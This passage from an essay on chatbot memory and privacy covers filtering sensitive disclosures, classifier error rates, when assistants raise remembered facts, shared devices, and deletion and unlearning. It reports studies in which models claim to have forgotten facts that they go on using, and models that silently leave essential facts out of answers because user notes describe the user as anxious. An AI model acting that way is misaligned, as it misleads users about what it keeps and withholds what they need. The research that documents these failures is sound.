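Making chats vanish by default is questionable because it combines keeping a disclosure out of memory with deleting the conversation. Keeping Ruth's relapse out of memory prevents it from affecting a later cover letter, and deleting the chat prevents a partner who borrows her laptop from reading it. But the chat also contains the advice she asked for, which she loses if she doesn't open the program for a day or two. The companion-app users who worried about losing their conversations would probably prefer that chats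 be saved by default, while someone who shares a computer with a violent partner would not. The setup screens could ask about deleting chats separately from memory.

### How often a classifier gets it wrong

A rule such as "don't save anything about my health" works only if the software can recognise health information. Mistral AI admits in *What is the Memories feature?* that it can't always do so reliably, so it asks users to consent to the processing of sensitive data before they can use memory.

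Xu and colleagues measured the problem with 1,300 messages. For each of the 15 categories, they collected 50 invented messages and 20 that real users had sent to chatbots, and they added 250 with nothing sensitive in them. Three researchers judged whether each category applied to each message, and their majority view became the right answer for each of the 19,500 yes-or-no decisions. Four language models then made the same decisions.

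Recall is the share of true labels that a model finds, and precision is the share of its labels that are true. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a recall of .944 and a precision of .664, so it missed about one in 18 true labels, and about one in three of the labels it applied was wrong. Roughly a tenth of the decisions were positive, so the last two columns below use a round figure of 2,000 true labels.

| Model | Recall | Precision | True labels missed | Wrong labels applied |
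|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | .944 | .664 | about 110 | about 960 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .931 | .644 | about 140 | about 1,030 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | .817 | .682 | about 370 | about 760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .796 | .439 | about 410 | about 2,030 |

The prototype used Qwen3.5-9B, which can run on the user's own computer but missed nearly one in five true labels. The models with better recall would require sending every message to another company's server for checking.

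FENCE keeps a chat out of memory if it matches even one category, so it would still exclude Ruth's confession if the classifier detected the drinking but missed the self-contempt. Excluding a message that belongs to only one category, such as a brief remark about feeling stupid at work, depends on the classifier detecting that category. An extra, wrong label may also be harmless. A chat about despair would stay out of memory whether or not the classifier also labelled it "negative self-image".

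In everyday use, though, a larger share of the flags would probably be wrong, because more than four fifths of the benchmark messages were sensitive and most of what people type to an assistant is not. The published scores imply that Gemini wrongly applied about 5.6% of the labels that the researchers had not applied. If that rate held in ordinary chats, and only 100 of every 10,000 decisions should be positive, Gemini would find 94 of the 100 true labels and apply about 550 false ones. Roughly six flags in seven would then be mistaken. The rate may well be lower for messages that are clearly not intimate, such as those about spreadsheets, but a company should measure it on ordinary traffic before it estimates how much useful memory the gate would block.

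A better model would remove only some of these errors. The three researchers all agreed on 93% of the decisions. Gemini's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on positive and negative cases, was .971 on those decisions but .660 where the researchers split two to one. Guessing would give .5. The researchers disagreed, for example, about whether a severe workplace injury counted as a traumatic experience. A better model can't settle cases like this, because people haven't agreed on the right answer. Even a classifier that perfectly identified messages about health couldn't determine whether a particular user wanted one forgotten.

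### The comparison with 15 people

To learn what users thought of the gate, Xu and colleagues recruited 15 people who used AI at least weekly and had at some point wanted it not to retain something. Each person tried two versions of a chatbot, in an order that varied between participants. One had ordinary memory settings, which let users view and delete saved notes. The other added FENCE. The researchers filled both accounts with 12 saved notes and eight old conversations, and wrote each person a fictional scenario modelled on something they had once regretted sharing. They asked participants to send a prepared message, then assume they didn't want the information kept and do whatever seemed right.

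With the ordinary settings, only three of the 15 participants found where to manage memory. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation. With FENCE, 12 of the 15 rated their understanding of what the system remembered higher, and the median rating rose from 3.5 to 4.5. Median trust rose from 3 to 4, and median usability from 5.75 to 6.25. Reported mental effort fell slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance. Participants no longer had to watch what the chatbot saved, but they had to think about which categories to choose.

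Their comments suggest why the gate appealed to them. One recalled late-night conversations in which they were "half awake" and would "ramble". Another liked that FENCE acted "before it even gets to the memory". Someone in Ruth's position won't open a settings menu at 2 a.m., but she might have set a rule earlier, when she was calmer.

These results come from a small group the researchers had selected for having the problem FENCE addresses. FENCE also added two things at once, the rules and the banner explaining them. The clearest gain was in understanding why the chatbot had or hadn't saved something, and the banner alone might have achieved much of that. A fairer comparison would be with an assistant that already leaves out sensitive topics and tells users so, as Claude now does.

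Xu and colleagues also conclude that the protection did not make the assistant less useful, because participants felt that the FENCE version met their needs better. The study was too short to show this. Its sessions lasted an hour, but forgetting a fact causes trouble weeks later, when the user has to explain it again.

### Fiction, other people and long chats

Several participants were willing to accept some over-blocking, reasoning that they could add a fact back later, but they would first have to notice that it was missing. A user who mentions a nut allergy during a tearful conversation may assume that the assistant has saved it, when the gate has discarded it along with everything else. A banner that says "kept out of memory" helps only if she realizes that it applies to the allergy.

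Fiction causes a different kind of mistake. One participant pointed out that a novelist may give a character a traumatic past and want the assistant to remember it for the next chapter. FENCE would detect the trauma and exclude the chat, even though the novelist wants it remembered. She can switch that chat to normal, but this becomes a nuisance if she often writes about trauma. A rule that exempted anything labelled as fiction would be worse, because people sometimes describe their own lives as a story or as a friend's problem. A setting for a single project would suit the novelist better, because she could tell the assistant once that everything in the project is invented.

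Facts about other people are harder to handle, because those people can't change the user's memory settings. Another participant noticed that a category called "personal identifying information" sounds as if it covers only the user. Ruth's lover may be married too, and if she decides that the assistant should remember her relationships, she also decides for him that it should remember his part in them.

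Personal agents, which act for a user across several apps, make this more pressing. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated computer that exists only in software, with the user's data stored on the same machine. But TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Muse's internal instructions have it map users' contacts, including people who don't use Muse. The virtual machine may protect those people from hackers, but it doesn't let them control what Muse records about them.

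An assistant needs to remember some facts about other people to be useful. A man who looks after his mother may need it to keep track of her dementia medication, and much of the help people want with work depends on knowing who their colleagues are. A reasonable rule would be to save ordinary facts about others by default, but save a sensitive fact only when the user asks the assistant to remember that particular fact. The man could then ask it to save his mother's medication list. If a user mentioned a friend's abortion in passing, the assistant wouldn't save it, even if she had allowed it to remember sensitive facts about herself.

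The last difficulty is how much to exclude. FENCE leaves out the whole conversation, and one participant objected that some chats run for months or years. If Ruth had used a single chat for everything since January, the assistant would remember none of it because of what she disclosed on one bad night. Another participant suggested removing only the sensitive details. That would save more, but the classifier's task would be harder because the rest of the chat can also reveal what she confessed. For example, the assistant might save that Ruth wants to avoid the pub on Fridays, or that she has stopped telling her husband where she goes. These notes would give away her secrets without mentioning drinking or an affair.

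Excluding the whole chat is therefore safer when the chat is short and mostly about one thing, as Ruth's was. In a chat that has run for months, the gate could exclude only the messages from the same sitting. Xu and colleagues didn't test this approach, and it would still fail if Ruth returned to the subject in half a sentence three weeks later.

### What the default should be

The default setting will determine what happens to most disclosures, since most people in the comparison failed to find the memory settings even when they had a reason to look. Xu and colleagues argue that the default should favour leaving things out, because forgetting something useful is easier to correct than saving something the user wanted forgotten. She can repeat what the assistant forgot, but she may not find out about an unwanted memory until it comes up, and she may still doubt that it has gone after deleting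 it.

The woman planning a wedding shows a weakness in this argument, because having to repeat her disclosure is what hurts her. But the second time she has to explain, she knows she wants the assistant to remember and can act on that. Ruth may not know there is anything to prevent. A default should protect the person who is less likely to notice the problem, so an assistant should keep intimate disclosures out of memory until the user chooses otherwise. The excluded categories should include shame and self-contempt as well as those on the legal lists.

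Memory would still provide much of its benefit, because the assistant often needs to know much less than the user disclosed. Saving "Leave alcohol out of recipes" would spare Ruth most of the unwelcome suggestions without recording that she relapsed. "Don't seat me near my father" would do the same for the wedding. Someone might still guess the reason, but that would expose less than a written account. An assistant could offer to save the short instruction instead of the story.

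The assistant then has to choose when to offer to save the disclosure. Claude shows its one-time notice in the chat when it first declines to save something sensitive. For Ruth that would be 2 a.m., when she is least able to judge what she will want tomorrow. Claude also now saves during the conversation, and The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* observes that this removes a pause at the end when a user might have decided against keeping the exchange. Asking Ruth the next morning whether to remember the relapse would give her time to think, but it would also bring up what she hoped to leave behind. A small button that stays in the old chat would be less intrusive, because she would see it only if she went back to read what she wrote.

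## When may an assistant bring up what it remembers?

Suppose Ruth goes back to the 2 a.m. chat and presses the button that lets the assistant remember her relapse, because she wants it to know the next time she asks for help with her drinking. A few days later she opens a new chat, pastes in a job ad for a sales manager, and asks for a cover letter and a list of similar jobs. She has agreed to let the assistant store the information about her relapse, but she hasn't said it may use it to help with her job search.

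In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 people who use AI companions and concluded that permission has layers. A user may let a companion remember a fact but not use it in a particular conversation, or let the fact shape an answer but not want it mentioned. Ruth's request for a cover letter shows why these layers matter.

The assistant could mention the relapse: "Since you've started drinking again, you might want a job without client dinners." Ruth would probably wince, but she would know that the assistant had taken the relapse into account and could tell it to stop. It could also let the note influence its work without mentioning it. The letter might undersell her, the tone might become soothing, and the list might fill up with part-time and junior posts. Or it could ignore the relapse and write from her work history.

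The assistant is right to ignore the relapse when writing the cover letter. The relapse has no bearing on what Ruth achieved in her last job, and the letter is going to an employer. If she had asked instead whether she could cope with client dinners three nights a week, the assistant would have needed to consider the relapse to advise her well. The stored fact and the advertisement are the same in both cases, so no rule about what to store could make the assistant ignore the relapse in one and consider it in the other.

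### Why silent influence is hard to contest

An answer that is influenced by the relapse but doesn't mention it is the worst of these for Ruth, because it looks like an ordinary answer. To notice the difference, she would have to compare the letter with the one the assistant would have written without the note, which she never sees. Even if she suspects something, she has no sentence to object to. The cancer survivor described by KC and colleagues could at least have read the hints about hospital visits in her draft insurance form, but Ruth would have no way to see a job that the assistant left off a list.

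In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) measured such omissions with 100 everyday questions, each with two or three facts that a good answer must include. For example, someone with an attached garage who asks where to put a generator out of the rain needs to hear about carbon monoxide. Five models answered each question twice with each set of notes in memory. One set described the user as anxious about detailed health or money information and "not good with numbers", and another contained irrelevant notes of similar length. Two other models checked the answers.

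| Model | Answers missing an essential fact, irrelevant notes | With anxiety notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5% | 12% |

The differences for the other two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, could be due to chance. For the three models shown, more than half of the answers with a gap gave no sign that anything was missing.

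The models also wrote notes of this kind themselves. In another test, a user remarked during an unrelated chat, such as one about organising a garage, that they got anxious and were hopeless with forms. GPT-6 Luna saved an instruction for later sessions to "use gentle, reassuring language and avoid making tasks feel overwhelming". A similar note about Ruth could affect how an assistant writes her cover letter. Four of the five models then left out essential facts more often than they did with neutral notes, but part of this came from having had an earlier chat at all. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek's increase was clear. DeepSeek's written reasoning provides stronger evidence. When the notes described the user as anxious, between 61% and 78% of its reasoning traces included a decision to withhold something because of who was asking, compared with 1% when the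 notes were neutral.

These results may not apply to Ruth's job list, because a note that someone finds detail overwhelming is close to a request for less detail, and a note about a relapse isn't a request at all. Cahyono also didn't show that the omissions did any harm. When a model played the user and made a plan from each answer, it made bad plans about equally often in nearly every condition, though a model can fill gaps from its own knowledge and a worried person may not. *The Personalization Trap*, by Fang, Xu and colleagues, provides more general evidence. They gave 15 models identical emotional scenarios with different user profiles, and the models interpreted the emotions differently depending on the profile. It is therefore plausible that a confession would affect careers advice, but these studies didn't test it.

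Telling the model to be careful only partly helps. Cahyono tried an instruction never to leave out anything important and to admit when details were missing. The models then admitted most of their gaps but still left out much of the missing content. Having the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile, and then write the answer around them, worked better. In one test, the notes described an anxious user who liked short answers, and the user also asked the assistant to keep it simple. DeepSeek left gaps in 47% of its answers without either method, 31% with the instruction, and 19% with the list.

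An assistant could work in the same order for Ruth, choosing jobs that fit her experience before it looks at anything personal. It wouldn't need to look at anything personal to write a cover letter. Guo and colleagues point out that a model told to ignore a memory still has it in its input, so a company that wants to guarantee the memory isn't used would need a separate step to remove it before the model starts writing.

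### Relief and drift

The case for using memory more freely is strongest for people who would otherwise have to explain themselves every day. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, a disabled researcher interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States over Zoom for about an hour each. They were blind or deaf, used wheelchairs, or had chronic or mental illnesses, and many had more than one disability. Most used an assistant at least twice a week, and a few had cut back their use. The researcher asked what they had told assistants about their disabilities and what happened when an assistant remembered, forgot or brought it up again.

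Seven of the 12 participants welcomed being remembered by an assistant. A wheelchair user was pleasantly surprised when ChatGPT, without being reminded, offered accessible ideas for an outing. A blind participant who was about to start paying for ChatGPT said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see." *When Disability Disclosure Travels* argues that memory is an accessibility feature for people who type slowly, and that designers who weaken it to protect privacy should notice whom that burdens. Participants also complained about assistants that failed to use information they already had. One had told the assistant about having muscular dystrophy, but when they mentioned feeling unwell, it suggested getting up and taking a walk.

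Other users want continuity too. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, people whose chatbot remembered readings from a wearable device praised its tailored replies far more often than a comparison group did, and both groups wanted it to remember more of their conversations. But people may not want memory in every answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own questions and had no consistent preference for those that drew on memories about them.

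The disabled participants objected when assistants used information in tasks where it didn't belong. One had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things in the morning. Whenever it later suggested a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, though no caregiver was there at that hour. When the same person asked for a restaurant to visit with a friend, the assistant said the restaurant didn't fit their diet. Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant began treating them as an employee of the clients' organisations.

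Two participants judged such cases by relevance. One said, "If it's relevant or related at all, that's fine." That participant also wanted the assistant to say where the information came from and why it was raising it now, which the paper calls provenance. These tests are sensible, but they rest on very few people's views. The participants were also mostly talking about practical needs, and their usual reaction to drift was annoyance, whereas a mistimed reminder of an affair would hurt more. And because the study relied on what people remembered noticing, it could not detect influence they hadn't noticed.

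Relevance is hard to judge. The participant with the restaurant problem rejected the idea of marking each message to be remembered or forgotten, because nobody can say in advance when a fact will matter. In practice, the model has to judge relevance when the user asks the later question. OpenAI says that ChatGPT decides which available information is relevant to a response. A model may treat a memory as relevant just because it shares a topic with the question. KC and colleagues therefore want systems to store each memory with the limits of the setting in which it was shared, so that similar meaning alone isn't enough to retrieve it.

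A feature that shows users which memories shaped a reply is easier to build. According to Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI now lets users see what information helped to personalise a reply and edit anything out of date. Such a list lets Ruth object to how a memory was used, provided she looks at it and it is complete. The assistant could also name its source in the reply itself, as in "I've suggested quieter jobs because you told me you were drinking again." That is honest, but it reminds her of something she didn't want to read about, which would otherwise have influenced the reply without being mentioned.

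I would draw a stricter rule from this conflict. If an assistant could not decently tell Ruth why it was steering her towards quieter jobs, it should not steer her there. The exception is when she has asked for the change. If she saved the instruction "Leave alcohol out of recipes", the assistant can follow it without comment, because she already knows why the recipes contain no alcohol.

### When the memory is wrong

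Both tests assume that the memory is accurate. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of a dataset by Chen and colleagues in which users judged whether an assistant should keep particular memories about them. Users wanted to keep 72% of the 1,079 memories in this version. Of the 299 memories classed as faulty, 108 were false, 55 inferred too much from what the user had said, 31 applied a fact in the wrong context, 17 were out of date, and only 11 overused private information.

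The figures may understate how much privacy matters, because the dataset covers memories in general and people judging a stored fact on its own can't foresee every conversation in which it will turn up. But they suggest that an assistant should check whether a memory is true, current and about the right person before considering whether it is relevant. Guo and colleagues heard similar complaints. One person said that a week was long enough to remember a passing mood. When another asked for an iced drink on a hot day, the companion brought up their old preference for avoiding cold drinks.

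Zhang and colleagues propose a way to catch bad memories before saving them. Their software generates three possible later requests: one where the memory ought to help, one where it should make no difference, and one where circumstances have changed. It then compares the answers a model gives with and without the memory. Ruth can't make this comparison herself. For her, a cover letter would be a request where her relapse should make no difference. The method is still crude. It matched users' own decisions 75% of the time, compared with 72% for saving everything.

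### Four rules and some hard cases

The simplest rule is to wait until the user raises the subject. If Ruth writes "It happened again", the assistant should know what she means, and asking her to start from the beginning would be unkind. The rule also helps users who want to put something behind them. One of Guo and colleagues' participants had opened a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of it. Another described a companion that kept returning to the details of a painful experience after the participant had tried to move on.

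Suppose Ruth asks for cocktail recipes without mentioning her own drinking. She may be hosting friends, writing a menu for work, or planning to drink alone. An assistant that waits for her to bring up her drinking will give her the recipes, as it would anybody, but a friend who knew about the relapse would at least hesitate.

A rule of mentioning the relapse whenever it is relevant would, by contrast, make the assistant raise it too often. A cocktail recipe is relevant to a relapse, so the rule permits "Are you sure that's wise, after last week?" Ruth is an adult who asked for a recipe, and she would learn that the assistant was monitoring her because of one confession. Guo and colleagues propose a stricter test, which asks whether leaving the memory out would make the answer worse and whether there is a reason to raise it now. Their own material shows how easily a system fails this test.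 A user had finished an exam, felt that it had gone well and wanted to celebrate. One reply suggested setting aside "the sleeplessness, and those worries", which reminded the user of them.

Asking Ruth for permission to use a memory can remind her of it. Asking first seems to respect her most, and one of the companion users wanted that, but if the assistant asks "May I take into account what you told me about your drinking?", she has read the reminder before she can say no. Guo and colleagues suggest a question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal what the user disclosed. For the cocktails, the assistant could ask "With or without alcohol?", as a barman might ask any customer. For the job list, it could ask whether any particular hours or working conditions matter to her. Questions like these, which would make sense from a stranger, let Ruth decide how much of her history to bring in.

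Such questions can make the assistant seem obtuse. In one of Guo and colleagues' test cases, a user worried about a delayed project and a lease renewal said that "that thing" was keeping them awake. Following the researchers' rules, the model said it couldn't guess which thing they meant. Without the rules, it named the two worries it knew about and asked which one the user meant, and both judge models preferred that response. The user had already brought up the worry, so naming the two possibilities revealed nothing new and saved the user some effort.

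With the cocktails, the assistant could also give the recipes and add two good ones without alcohol, as many cookbooks do. It doesn't mention that a memory influenced the answer, but Ruth still gets what she asked for and can see everything that was added. Leaving out the strong drinks, or pretending not to know any, would make the decision for her. The distinction between adding and removing works less well for the job list, because the order of a list can steer people even when nothing is missing.

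The remaining rule is that the assistant should bring up what it remembers, unasked, when safety is at stake. Suppose Ruth had also said on the bad night that she sometimes thought about ending her life, and a week later she asks how strong her sleeping tablets are. If the assistant waits for her to mention it again, she could die. It should say that it remembers what she told it and ask directly whether she is thinking of harming herself, even if hearing it repeated embarrasses her.

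Most cases are less clear, and the hardest is a week when nothing alarming happens. Should an assistant that helped Ruth through a crisis ask how she is when she returns for help with a cover letter? Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, give some reason to think it should. They simulated 14,256 long relationships between an assistant with memory and users modelled on 22 real people who had donated their chat histories. After 30 ordinary sessions, the simulated user went through a crisis of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety, and 30 more sessions followed. The assistant rarely gave openly counterproductive advice, but it often left out things that the mental-health professionals advising the study expected, such as following up and planning next steps.

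The same simulations show how speaking up can go wrong. After a crisis, the assistant's advice fitted the user's readiness less well than in matched conversations without a crisis, mainly because it made recommendations too early. It did this most when recovery had stalled, when a person may be least able to act on them. The users were simulated, so the study can't show how real people would react to the silence or the advice. An interview by Guo and colleagues gives a hint about real users. The participant's companion sent the message "are you okay?" two days after a low mood, while the participant was happily singing karaoke.

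A company could avoid some of this by having the assistant ask Ruth, before the crisis conversation ends, whether she would like it to check in next time. She may not judge well at 2 a.m., but if she says yes and later regrets it, she only has to dismiss one short question. If she says no, the assistant should stay quiet about that night until she raises it or a later message suggests danger.

I think an assistant should ordinarily wait for the user to bring up an intimate disclosure, and should treat a request as doing so only if it can't answer well without the memory. If it is unsure, it should ask something it could have asked a stranger. A serious risk to someone's safety overrides both rules. This approach would sometimes make the assistant less perceptive than a good friend. Users who want it to act more like a friend should be able to choose that, as they can choose whether it remembers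 them at all.

### When someone else is reading

So far, Ruth has been the one using the assistant. If her husband borrows the laptop and asks for a dinner recipe, the assistant would reveal her relapse by replying, "I've left out the wine, since you're trying to stop drinking again." He wasn't trying to find out about her drinking, and she may never find out how he learned.

Sharing of this kind is common. One of the disabled participants used a sibling's paid ChatGPT account and wanted to control only who could get into it. If nobody else could, the participant was happy for the assistant to remember everything. Securing access is a reasonable alternative to restraint, because if only the user can get in, the assistant could speak freely about what it remembers. *AIM* (2026), a design for assistants that serve several people, takes a step in this direction by recording who owns each memory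 and whether it is private or shared. But this depends on identifying who is typing, and when Ruth's husband uses her laptop while she is logged in, his questions look like hers.

Waiting for the user to raise a subject gives no protection against a husband who poses as the user and types "What have I told you about my marriage?" A company could require a passcode or fingerprint before the assistant recalls anything intimate, much as some phones do for private notes. The same lock would also have to cover the old transcript, because he could otherwise read the disclosures there.

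Speaking a remembered detail aloud is riskier than showing it on a screen, because anyone in the room can hear it. The participant with the sibling's account connects a braille display to their phone and turns off the screen and the voice, so that nobody nearby can follow. An assistant that read a remembered diagnosis aloud from a kitchen speaker would defeat that precaution.

An assistant needs to apply even the safety rule carefully. If a woman has told an assistant that she is afraid of her partner, a message such as "Last week you said he had threatened you" could put her in danger if he sees it. The assistant should still follow up, but with a question that doesn't reveal what she disclosed, such as how her week has been. She can then decide whether it is safe to answer.

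## What should happen when a user asks the assistant to forget?

The morning after her confession, Ruth opens a new chat and types, "Please forget what I told you last night." Her request could mean three things. She may want deletion, so that nobody can read those messages again. She may be content with suppression, where the record remains but the assistant never brings it up. Or she may mostly want reassurance that the assistant won't hold it against her, which is what a friend usually means by answering "forget I said that" with "already forgotten".

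That convention works between friends because neither can forget on request. Software can erase a record, so Ruth has good reason to take the same words literally when an assistant uses them. If she believes the chat has been deleted and lends her husband the laptop, the reassurance will have done her more harm than no answer.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* adds two more motives. The fact may be out of date, in which case a correction is enough, or the user may fear that an assistant connected to other software will leak it, which calls for deletion. The assistant can't tell from "forget that" alone which motive the user has.

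### Why "I've forgotten it" may be false

A language model can write "I've forgotten that," but the stored record remains unless the application also runs a command to delete it. The paper *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* shows failures to forget in three products. After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Microsoft's Copilot said it would not retain a sensitive detail, and the detail was removed from its saved memories, but Copilot still referred to it because it remained in the chat. In Gemini, a user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but Gemini's remaining replies still revealed the city.

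The same paper measured how often this happens, using 100 invented people who each told a model ten facts about themselves and later asked it to remove one. Before the request, OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-nano answered every question about those facts correctly. Afterwards it still answered 96% of them, despite a standing instruction to remove whatever the user asked it to. A second small model, gpt-5-nano, answered 98.5%. Newer and larger models may comply more often, but a model that complies by not mentioning the fact is only suppressing it, because the fact is still in the model's input.

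In another test, gpt-5-nano's accuracy on questions about facts it had been asked to forget rose from 89% to 95%, possibly because each request quoted the fact and so put a fresh copy near the end of the conversation. Ruth would do the same if she wrote "forget that I'm having an affair". An application should therefore keep the retraction out of memory, as DeLLM, the paper's prototype, does by default.

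### What the controls remove

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in 2024, it told users who wanted ChatGPT to forget something to "just tell it". By late October 2026, OpenAI was telling users that the steps depend on where the information is. To remove a saved fact, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it. They then have to check the memory summary, their archived chats, their files and any connected apps.

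When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from her account immediately. OpenAI deletes its own copy within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat for security or legal obligations or has already separated it from her identity. A memory that ChatGPT saved from the chat can remain, as can a file in her Library. If she deletes only the saved memory, the chat remains, and ChatGPT may continue to use it if she allows ChatGPT to refer to her chat history.

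ChatGPT's memory summary has an option called "Don't mention this again". It "reduces future references" but leaves the original source in place, so ChatGPT may still mention the subject. Another option, "Delete and turn off memory", clears the remembered information shown in the summary but keeps Ruth's past chats. If she turns memory back on next spring, ChatGPT may create new memories from the same 2 a.m. conversation.

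A temporary chat would have spared her most of this. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, such a chat creates no memories and stays out of her history, although the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days. But if she later saves the chat to keep the advice, it becomes a regular chat, and ChatGPT may use it to personalise other answers.

Even with memory off, ChatGPT can still use earlier chats for safety. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 39%.

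That is a good reason to keep such notes, since a person in danger may turn memory off or retract what she said. But in its announcement, OpenAI says only that it keeps them for a "limited time", and it describes no way for users to read or correct them. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. They wouldn't cover Ruth's affair, but if she had talked about ending her life, an assistant that told her it had forgotten everything could be wrong.

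Claude also keeps memory separate from chats. If Ruth deletes a conversation, the memory entries that came from it remain until she removes them herself. If she pauses memory as a precaution, every entry stays, and she can't delete a single entry until she turns memory back on. She can also tell Claude in a chat to forget something, which takes effect from her next conversation.

Google lets Gemini users delete everything from the last hour, the last day or a period they choose, which suits someone who regrets what they said on a single night. But if they have shared a chat through a public link, deleting the chat doesn't delete the link.

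| Action | What goes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: delete a chat | The transcript, from her account at once | Saved memories and files; the company's copy for up to 30 days, or longer under the exceptions |
| ChatGPT: delete a saved memory | The note | The chat; a log for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | Some or all later mentions | The chat, file or email it came from |
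| ChatGPT: "Delete and turn off memory" | Remembered information in the summary | Past chats, which can produce new memories later |
| ChatGPT: leave a temporary chat unsaved | Her access to the conversation | The company's copy for up to 30 days |
| Claude: delete a chat | The transcript, from her history at once | Memory entries; the company's copy for up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Claude: pause memory | Use of what Claude has saved | Every entry |
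| Claude: reset memory | All entries, including those for projects | Past chats |
| Gemini: delete activity | The chat, first from view and then from storage | Public links; copies that human reviewers have read, for up to three years |

### Why copies outlive the original

Ruth could go through every row for her assistant and still leave something behind, because a memory system writes new text from old text. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells an assistant her door code. That evening, the assistant saves the code as a fact and writes a summary of the day. A week later, it uses the summary to write an entry in her profile. Deleting her original message leaves the saved fact, the summary and the profile entry in place.

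The system also turns each memory into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets software search by meaning. Someone with access to those numbers can often reconstruct much of the original text. Backups hold more copies. Ameur and colleagues found that the delete function in mem0, an open-source memory program, copied the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

The researchers planted secrets in ten long conversations, had a language model write memories from them, and then deleted the secrets. After ordinary deletion, an attacker who later obtained every file and the current encryption keys could recover 70 of the 71 secrets. Borrowing Ruth's laptop wouldn't give her husband the company's database, so the result matters more for a data breach or a dishonest employee.

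*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory systems, calls the usual approach to forgetting "a retrieval edit, not an erasure". The system makes one copy harder to find but leaves the copies made from it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a claim in a user's profile can stay active after the conversation behind it is gone. One remedy is to rebuild the profile regularly from the remaining chats. The website mythos.one reports that Claude's older memory, a summary of past chats, dropped deleted conversations this way. Claude's newer memory stores separate entries, which remain when the chat is deleted.

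*REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory assistant for people with memory loss whose designers built in deletion from the start. They count a deletion as failed if anything derived from the deleted record can still be retrieved. Early versions spread each memory over three databases, so a deletion could succeed in two and leave the memory retrievable from the third. The designers therefore moved everything into one database.

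DeLLM, the prototype from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, records which earlier messages were in the model's context for each reply. If the user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every reply written with that message in context, then every reply written with any of those replies in context, and so on. To avoid deleting whole conversations, it gives the model only the few earlier messages most related to each question. In the test with the 100 invented people, correct answers about deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5%, and answers about other facts hardly changed. Deleting messages that resembled the request worked much less well. To forget as thoroughly as DeLLM, that method had to remove so much that accuracy on the other facts fell to about 26%.

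Ameur and colleagues go further and cover backups as well, by encrypting each memory with a key that depends on its sources. If a model saw m items when it wrote a memory d, the key to d is

k_d = H(k₁ ∥ … ∥ k_m ∥ r_d),

where k₁ to k_m are the keys to those items, r_d is a secret value belonging to d, and H is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. When Ruth deletes her message, the system destroys its means of computing that message's key. It then can't compute the key to any summary written from the message, including a copy in last month's backup, and nobody has to find the copies first. In the same attack, this method left none of the 71 secrets readable.

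Erasing everything the model wrote with the deleted message in view also destroys memories that didn't use that message. If users delete a random share p of their messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. At p = 1%, that is 96% for a memory written from four messages and 37% for one written from a hundred. In the experiment, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions with earlier summaries in view, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Having the model rewrite the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the quality of its answers.

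Deleting the whole conversation, though crude, is right for Ruth's chat. Nearly everything the assistant wrote that night depended on her confession, so she loses little else. Traces in her other chats are harder to deal with. She may have asked for a hotel an hour from home, a way to hide notifications, and a restaurant where nobody from her husband's office goes.

In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested such traces with 456 secrets hidden in long invented conversations. For each secret, they wrote ordinary messages that revealed it only in combination. They deleted every message that stated the secret, then had a model choose ten of 20 other messages to delete. In the simplest memory system, which stores every message word for word, the assistant answered only 8% to 11% of questions about the secrets. The same models answered 41% to 46% when given the surviving clues directly.

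The researchers designed these secrets to leave clues, so a real confession may leave fainter ones. Even so, if Ruth asked the assistant about the affair and got a blank answer, she couldn't conclude that the information was gone, because the assistant's search might have missed the clues. No company can reasonably find every hotel booking after a vague retraction, but it can avoid claiming that it has.

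### Removal from a trained model

If the company used Ruth's chat to train a model, deleting her records doesn't change that model. The model contains no separate record of her chat to remove, because each parameter also reflects text from many other people. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

The strictest standard is easy to state. Let D be the training data, D_f the part to forget, and A the training procedure. Exact unlearning has to produce models with the same probabilities as

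A(D ∖ D_f),

which means training from the beginning without D_f. The standard refers to probabilities because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Retraining meets it by definition, but repeating a large training run whenever someone regrets a message would be impractical.

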